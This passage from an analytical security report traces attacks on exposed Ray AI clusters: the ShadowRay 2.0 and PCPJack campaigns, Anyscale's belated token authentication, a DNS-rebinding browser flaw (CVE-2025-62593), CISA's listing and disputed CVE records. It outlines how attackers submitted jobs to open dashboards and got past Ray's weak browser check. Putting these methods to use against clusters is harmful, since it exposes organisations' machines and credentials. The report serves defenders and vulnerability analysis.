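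The infected machines fetched updates every 15 minutes from GitLab, a site where programmers share code. GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November after Oligo reported it. By 10 November the attackers had moved to GitHub, a similar site. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, but they opened a new account there within two hours. Removing accounts slowed the campaign for a few days at most, and the clusters stayed exposed throughout.

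### Exposed is not compromised

In their November report, Lumelsky and Elbaz wrote in one place that more than 200,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet, and in another that more than 230,000 were. They said that some were honeypots, decoy machines that researchers set up to attract attackers, and that "a portion" were vulnerable or already compromised, but they did not say how large that portion was.

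SecurityWeek's *Two-Year-Old Ray AI Framework Flaw Exploited in Ongoing Campaign* did not distinguish exposed servers from compromised ones. Oligo had written that many of the exposed servers belonged to start-ups, research laboratories and AI systems in the cloud, but SecurityWeek reported that many such servers had been compromised. It also stated as fact that the campaign had been active since September 2024, when Oligo had said only that this was possible.

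Oligo's figure of 200,000 is doubtful even as a count of exposed machines. Oligo gave the earlier level as a few thousand servers but labelled a chart of the growth "10x", which does not fit a rise from a few thousand to 200,000. In 2024 it had given TechTarget a figure of about 500 addresses. Censys' *State of the Internet 2026 Preview* (2026) reports about 183,000 addresses exposing any of 43 AI tools in October 2025, fewer than Oligo counted for Ray alone. Ray may not be among the 43, and honeypots could account for some of the difference. Exposure probably grew a great deal, but nobody has shown that it reached 200,000 real clusters.

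Lumelsky and Elbaz also argued that the wider security community accepts CVE-2023-48022 as a genuine vulnerability, citing its presence in the NVD, OSV and ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods. MITRE's ShadowRay entry, created in December 2024, dates the first campaign from September 2023 to March 2024. These listings are weaker support than they seem, because the MITRE entry cites Oligo's own report for every technique and NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* still carries the disputed tag.

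Their own account partly supports Anyscale's description. They wrote that the attackers simply used Ray's features as designed, and called the problem "a configuration vulnerability at scale". Anyscale could have agreed with "configuration vulnerability", but "at scale" is harder for it to answer. A maker can anticipate a mistake that so many users make, and a login would have stopped strangers from submitting jobs even where the firewall was misconfigured.

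### TeamPCP and PCPJack

In December 2025 a group called TeamPCP began attacking Ray dashboards along with several other kinds of cloud software. Morag, a researcher at the security company Flare, identified 185 servers that the group had compromised through Docker, a tool for packaging and running programs, so the count does not measure its attacks on Ray. He traced 182 of them to a single control server. Oligo lists the same address for ShadowRay 2.0, as a server that supplied malicious files. TeamPCP may have been one of the groups competing for Ray clusters in November 2025, or it may have shared or taken over someone else's server.

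On 28 April 2026, researchers at the security company SentinelOne found a rival's program that began by deleting TeamPCP's tools from infected machines. SentinelLABS's *PCPJack* describes it as a worm, a program that spreads between machines by itself. The worm steals credentials for cloud services, payment systems and cryptocurrency wallets. Unlike the earlier attackers on Ray, its operator installed no miners, and SentinelLABS expected the operator to make money from fraud, spam, extortion or selling stolen access.

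PCPJack scans cloud providers' addresses for exposed Ray dashboards and, after infecting a machine, searches the victim's internal network for Ray's usual port. When it finds an open Ray cluster, it submits a job that collects credentials and installs the worm. SentinelLABS analysed the program's code, so its report shows what PCPJack can do but not how many Ray clusters it infected.

Bishop Fox warned in 2023 that attackers could reach Ray from a local network, and the PCPJack worm does this automatically when it searches internal networks. A cluster that is closed to the internet and passes Anyscale's port check could still be infected from a neighbouring machine. SentinelLABS advised requiring authentication for management services such as Docker and Kubernetes even when they are not exposed to the internet, and the same reasoning applies to Ray.

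SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) reported in August that CISA had confirmed attacks using CVE-2025-62593, a separate flaw that let attackers reach Ray through a developer's web browser.

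## Optional authentication and newer flaws, November 2025 to December 2026

On 26 November 2025, Anyscale released Ray 2.52.0, the first version with built-in authentication, which it had promised two years earlier. Oligo found ShadowRay 2.0 that same month. Authentication was off by default, so upgrading alone did not close an open Jobs API. The release also fixed CVE-2025-62593, a flaw that let a web page run commands on a developer's computer.

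### How the token works

The login is a token, a secret string that every machine in the cluster and every program connecting to it must have. When token authentication is on, Ray drops any request that lacks the right token. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025), Anyscale's announcement of the feature, says the check covers the dashboard, its programming interface, and the internal services that Ray's machines use to coordinate. It also covers Ray Client, which a password on the dashboard alone would not have protected.

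Saglam called the lack of a login a missing layer in Ray's security. He wrote that relying on the network had been enough for trusted environments but was "not ideal for shared or cloud-hosted deployments". This concedes more than Anyscale did in 2023, because many Ray clusters run in the cloud.

The token does not replace a closed network. Ray sends it as plain text over unencrypted connections, so anyone who can read the traffic can copy it. Ray's documentation therefore tells users not to expose a cluster directly to the internet without encryption, and suggests a virtual private network or an SSH tunnel. Tokens do not expire, and a cluster keeps the same one for as long as it runs. By default, Ray also stores the token as plain text in the user's home directory, where a credential-stealing program could find it.

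A shared token also does not resolve Bishop Fox's complaint about permissions, because a colleague who needs it to view the dashboard can use it to submit jobs.

### When the default changed

The feature was off until the user set an environment variable, although Anyscale's announcement had said it would ship as an "opt-out", which normally means on until the user turns it off. The default began to change about ten months later with Ray 2.59.0, which pepy.tech's download statistics page, *ray*, dates to 2 October 2026.

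| Ray version | Script that starts its own local cluster | Head node started by hand | Remote cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.51 and earlier | No tokens | No tokens | No tokens |
| 2.52 to 2.58 | Off by default | Off by default | Off by default |
| 2.59 and 2.60 | On, and Ray creates a token | On if the machine already has a token, otherwise open with a warning | Off by default |
| 2.61 | On, and Ray creates a token | Will not start without a token | On by default |

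In late November 2026, the newest Ray release on PyPI, the main index for Python packages, was 2.60.1. Until Ray 2.61 is released, a user who starts a head node on a machine without a token gets an open cluster, as in 2023, although Ray now logs a warning.

Anyscale changed the default first for clusters on a single machine and last for remote clusters, although the ShadowRay attackers had mostly targeted clusters exposed to the internet. The order makes technical sense because programs running under one user account on one machine can all read the same token file. On a remote cluster, somebody has to distribute the token to every machine and client, and those without it stop working. This fits Oligo's 2024 account that Anyscale had put off adding a login partly because it would break existing programs.

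According to Ray's development documentation, version 2.61 is meant to reduce that work. The command that launches a cluster in the cloud will create a token and copy it to each machine. Authentication, which used to be off by default, will be on by default, so owners who want no login will have to turn it off on every machine and client. A machine whose setting does not match the rest of the cluster will fail to connect.

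The change will take time to reach users. In the quarter that pepy.tech measured, the eight most downloaded versions were all between 2.53 and 2.58 and made up just over half of all downloads. Version 2.56.1 had 14 per cent of downloads, against 5.3 per cent for 2.58.0. These figures suggest that many users stay a few versions behind, but they are little evidence of whether people avoid the new default, since Ray 2.59 had only just come out and the count includes automated downloads.

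### A web page that could reach a private cluster

Developers often try out Ray on a laptop, where the dashboard can be set to accept connections only from programs on the same machine. Those programs include the web browser, which runs code from outside websites. Under Anyscale's 2023 advice, such a cluster would still count as safe because outsiders cannot connect to it directly.

To prevent this attack, Ray's developers had made the dashboard refuse job submissions that appeared to come from a browser, which it recognised by the name that browsers send with each request. A comment in the code, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025), calls this test "very weak". The developers relied on it anyway because they believed that a web page could not change the name. Firefox and Safari let pages change it, as the web standard allows, but a bug in Chrome prevents this, so the attack did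 not work there.

Browsers have another defence, the same-origin policy, which normally stops a page on one site from freely exchanging data with another. The attack bypassed it with DNS rebinding, an old technique that makes the browser treat the attacker's website and the local Ray dashboard as the same site. With both defences bypassed, an attacker could run commands on a developer's laptop if the developer merely opened a malicious page, or an ordinary page with a malicious advertisement. The attacker could also use the browser to attack Ray clusters elsewhere in a company's private network.

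Jonathan Leitschuh, then at Socket, built the working attack and reported it. The advisory credits the idea for evading the browser check to an Oligo researcher, apparently Lumelsky, who co-wrote the ShadowRay 2.0 report.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) gives the flaw a critical CVSS score of 9.6. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62593* rates it one step lower, as important, because the attack only works if someone visits a malicious page and the DNS rebinding succeeds. The CVSS score already accounts for the visit, but it is also based on a changed scope, the property on which huntr and NIST had disagreed in 2023. With an unchanged scope, the score would be 8.8, which is high rather than critical.

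Ray 2.52.0 replaced the name check with proper controls on requests from websites, but according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026), these did not cover delete requests until Ray 2.54.0. Before then, a web page could delete jobs or shut down Ray Serve, the part of Ray that runs finished models for users. This flaw, CVE-2026-27482, let an attacker disrupt work but not run commands.

### Why Anyscale accepted this flaw

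Anyscale could call CVE-2025-62593 a vulnerability without abandoning its 2023 argument that Ray's bugs gave nothing new to people who could already submit jobs. This flaw let a stranger's website, which is outside the security boundary, gain access it was never meant to have.

The flaw undermines the advice that went with that position, which was that isolating the network would make a login unnecessary. A developer could follow that advice and still lose control of the machine, because the attack works even when nothing is exposed to the internet, and a firewall that allows ordinary browsing will not stop it.

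The advisory that the Ray project published attributes the flaw to the developers' "longstanding decision" not to authenticate requests. The researcher who reported the flaw seems to have written much of the advisory, which includes a first-person account of testing the attack, so it is not quite an admission by Anyscale. The fix in 2.52.0 works with tokens switched off, so requiring a login was not the only possible remedy. But a token would have stopped the attack even with the weak browser check in place, because a malicious page cannot read or guess it. It would also have blocked the deletion requests that Ray's developers overlooked when they repaired the check.

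### CISA's listing

On 17 August 2026 CISA added the flaw to its *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*, a list of flaws that attackers have used. US federal civilian agencies had until 20 August to patch Ray or stop using it, one of the shortest deadlines CISA sets, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch after a flaw in the Ray AI*. CISA did not describe the attacks. In an earlier assessment, attached to MITRE's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) two days after publication, CISA had recorded only a proof of concept, a demonstration of the attack.

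Godinho's *RondoDox Botnet* documents an early attempt to exploit CVE-2025-62593, made by a botnet that tries large numbers of known flaws on anything it can reach. The security company Bitsight saw the attempt on its honeypots on 24 November 2025. This was two days before the CVE record appeared, but the attackers could already use the available demonstration code. The attempt would have failed against Ray because the requests used a name beginning with "Mozilla", which Ray's check refused.

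The RondoDox attempt also targeted machines on the internet directly, not through a browser. On an exposed Ray cluster without tokens, an attacker doesn't need a browser flaw to submit a job. A company that watches for attacks on exposed machines would therefore find it hard to tell attacks that use this flaw from those that use the missing login. CISA may have evidence of attacks through browsers, or it may have counted direct attacks on open dashboards under the newer number.

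An agency with three days to act can stop the browser attack by upgrading to 2.52.0, but an exposed dashboard will remain as open as before unless the agency also turns on token authentication or restricts network access.

Anyscale replied on 19 August in a post by Saglam (2026), *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*. Saglam called the listing accurate and told users of older versions that upgrading was "the entire remediation", which is true only for the browser flaw. He also recommended tokens for development machines as well as production clusters, and said Anyscale was working towards making them the default, but gave no date.

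He also told users to keep their networks closed, because isolation and authentication are "complementary controls, not alternatives to each other". Anyscale had worried in 2023 that a login would lead people to neglect the network, but by 2026 it was asking them to maintain both. The post still describes every machine inside the boundary as in effect authorised to submit work, which is no longer true when token authentication is on.

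### A record that lasted six days

VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities and can assign CVE numbers, published CVE-2025-34351 on the day Ray 2.52.0 came out. It treated the disabled login as a flaw in its own right because a stranger who could reach a new Ray cluster could still run commands on it unless the owner had changed a setting. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* credits Leitschuh and gives the flaw a CVSS version 4 score of 9.3.

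VulnCheck withdrew the record on 2 December at MITRE's request. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) explains that, under the CVE Program's dispute policy, the record did not identify a valid vulnerability "based on the vendor's product security model". The current text adds that the record conflicts with CVE-2023-48022. VulnCheck probably added that sentence on 9 December, the date OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) gives for the last change.

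The overlap is a good reason for withdrawing the record, since both numbers refer to the same open interface. The programme also accepted Anyscale's security model as a reason, which is harder to reconcile with how MITRE has treated the older record, CVE-2023-48022. Anyscale objected to that record on the basis of the same model, but MITRE has kept it and only marked it as disputed, without taking a side.

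GitHub did not follow the rejection immediately. In February 2026, its advisory, copied in OSV's *GHSA-gx77-xgc2-4888* (2025), still listed Ray's having authentication disabled by default as a critical flaw.

### The disputed records in 2026

MITRE has updated the text of CVE-2023-48022 but has not withdrawn the "disputed" tag. The NVD version, last modified on 17 December 2025, keeps Anyscale's objection and adds that customers on Ray 2.52.0 or later can choose to use token authentication.

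The databases that package scanners rely on now list the flaw too. GitHub's entry, in OSV's *GHSA-6wgj-66m2-xxp2* (2023), covers every version up to 2.49.2, which was probably the newest when GitHub reviewed it in September 2025. The database for Python packages added the flaw on 29 June 2026, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-517* (2026) shows the same cut-off. Scanners that use these entries will therefore stop warning about the open Jobs API at version 2.50.0, although Ray 2.50 and 2.51 had no token login either.

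Users of 2.50 and 2.51 should at least get a warning to upgrade to 2.52.0 because of CVE-2025-62593. After they upgrade, the scanner will report neither flaw, even though the Jobs API may still accept commands from anyone who can reach it.

CISA does not appear to list CVE-2023-48022 in its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The catalogue had no entry for Anyscale or Ray in August 2025, 17 months after Oligo first reported attacks, and NVD's page showed no sign of a listing in June 2026. This is odd because the public evidence of attacks through the missing login is far stronger than the evidence for the browser flaw. CISA may have left it out because it could not point agencies to a fixed version.

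VulnCheck added CVE-2023-48023, the SSRF flaw in the other disputed record, to its own list of exploited flaws on 7 December 2026, according to *anyscale ray* (Torres, 2026), an alert on a site that collects such listings. Torres had not confirmed the attacks, and CISA did not list the flaw. The alert also states that no fix has been verified, although Ray 2.8.1 fixed the flaw, and it reproduces MITRE's description, which still omits the fix.
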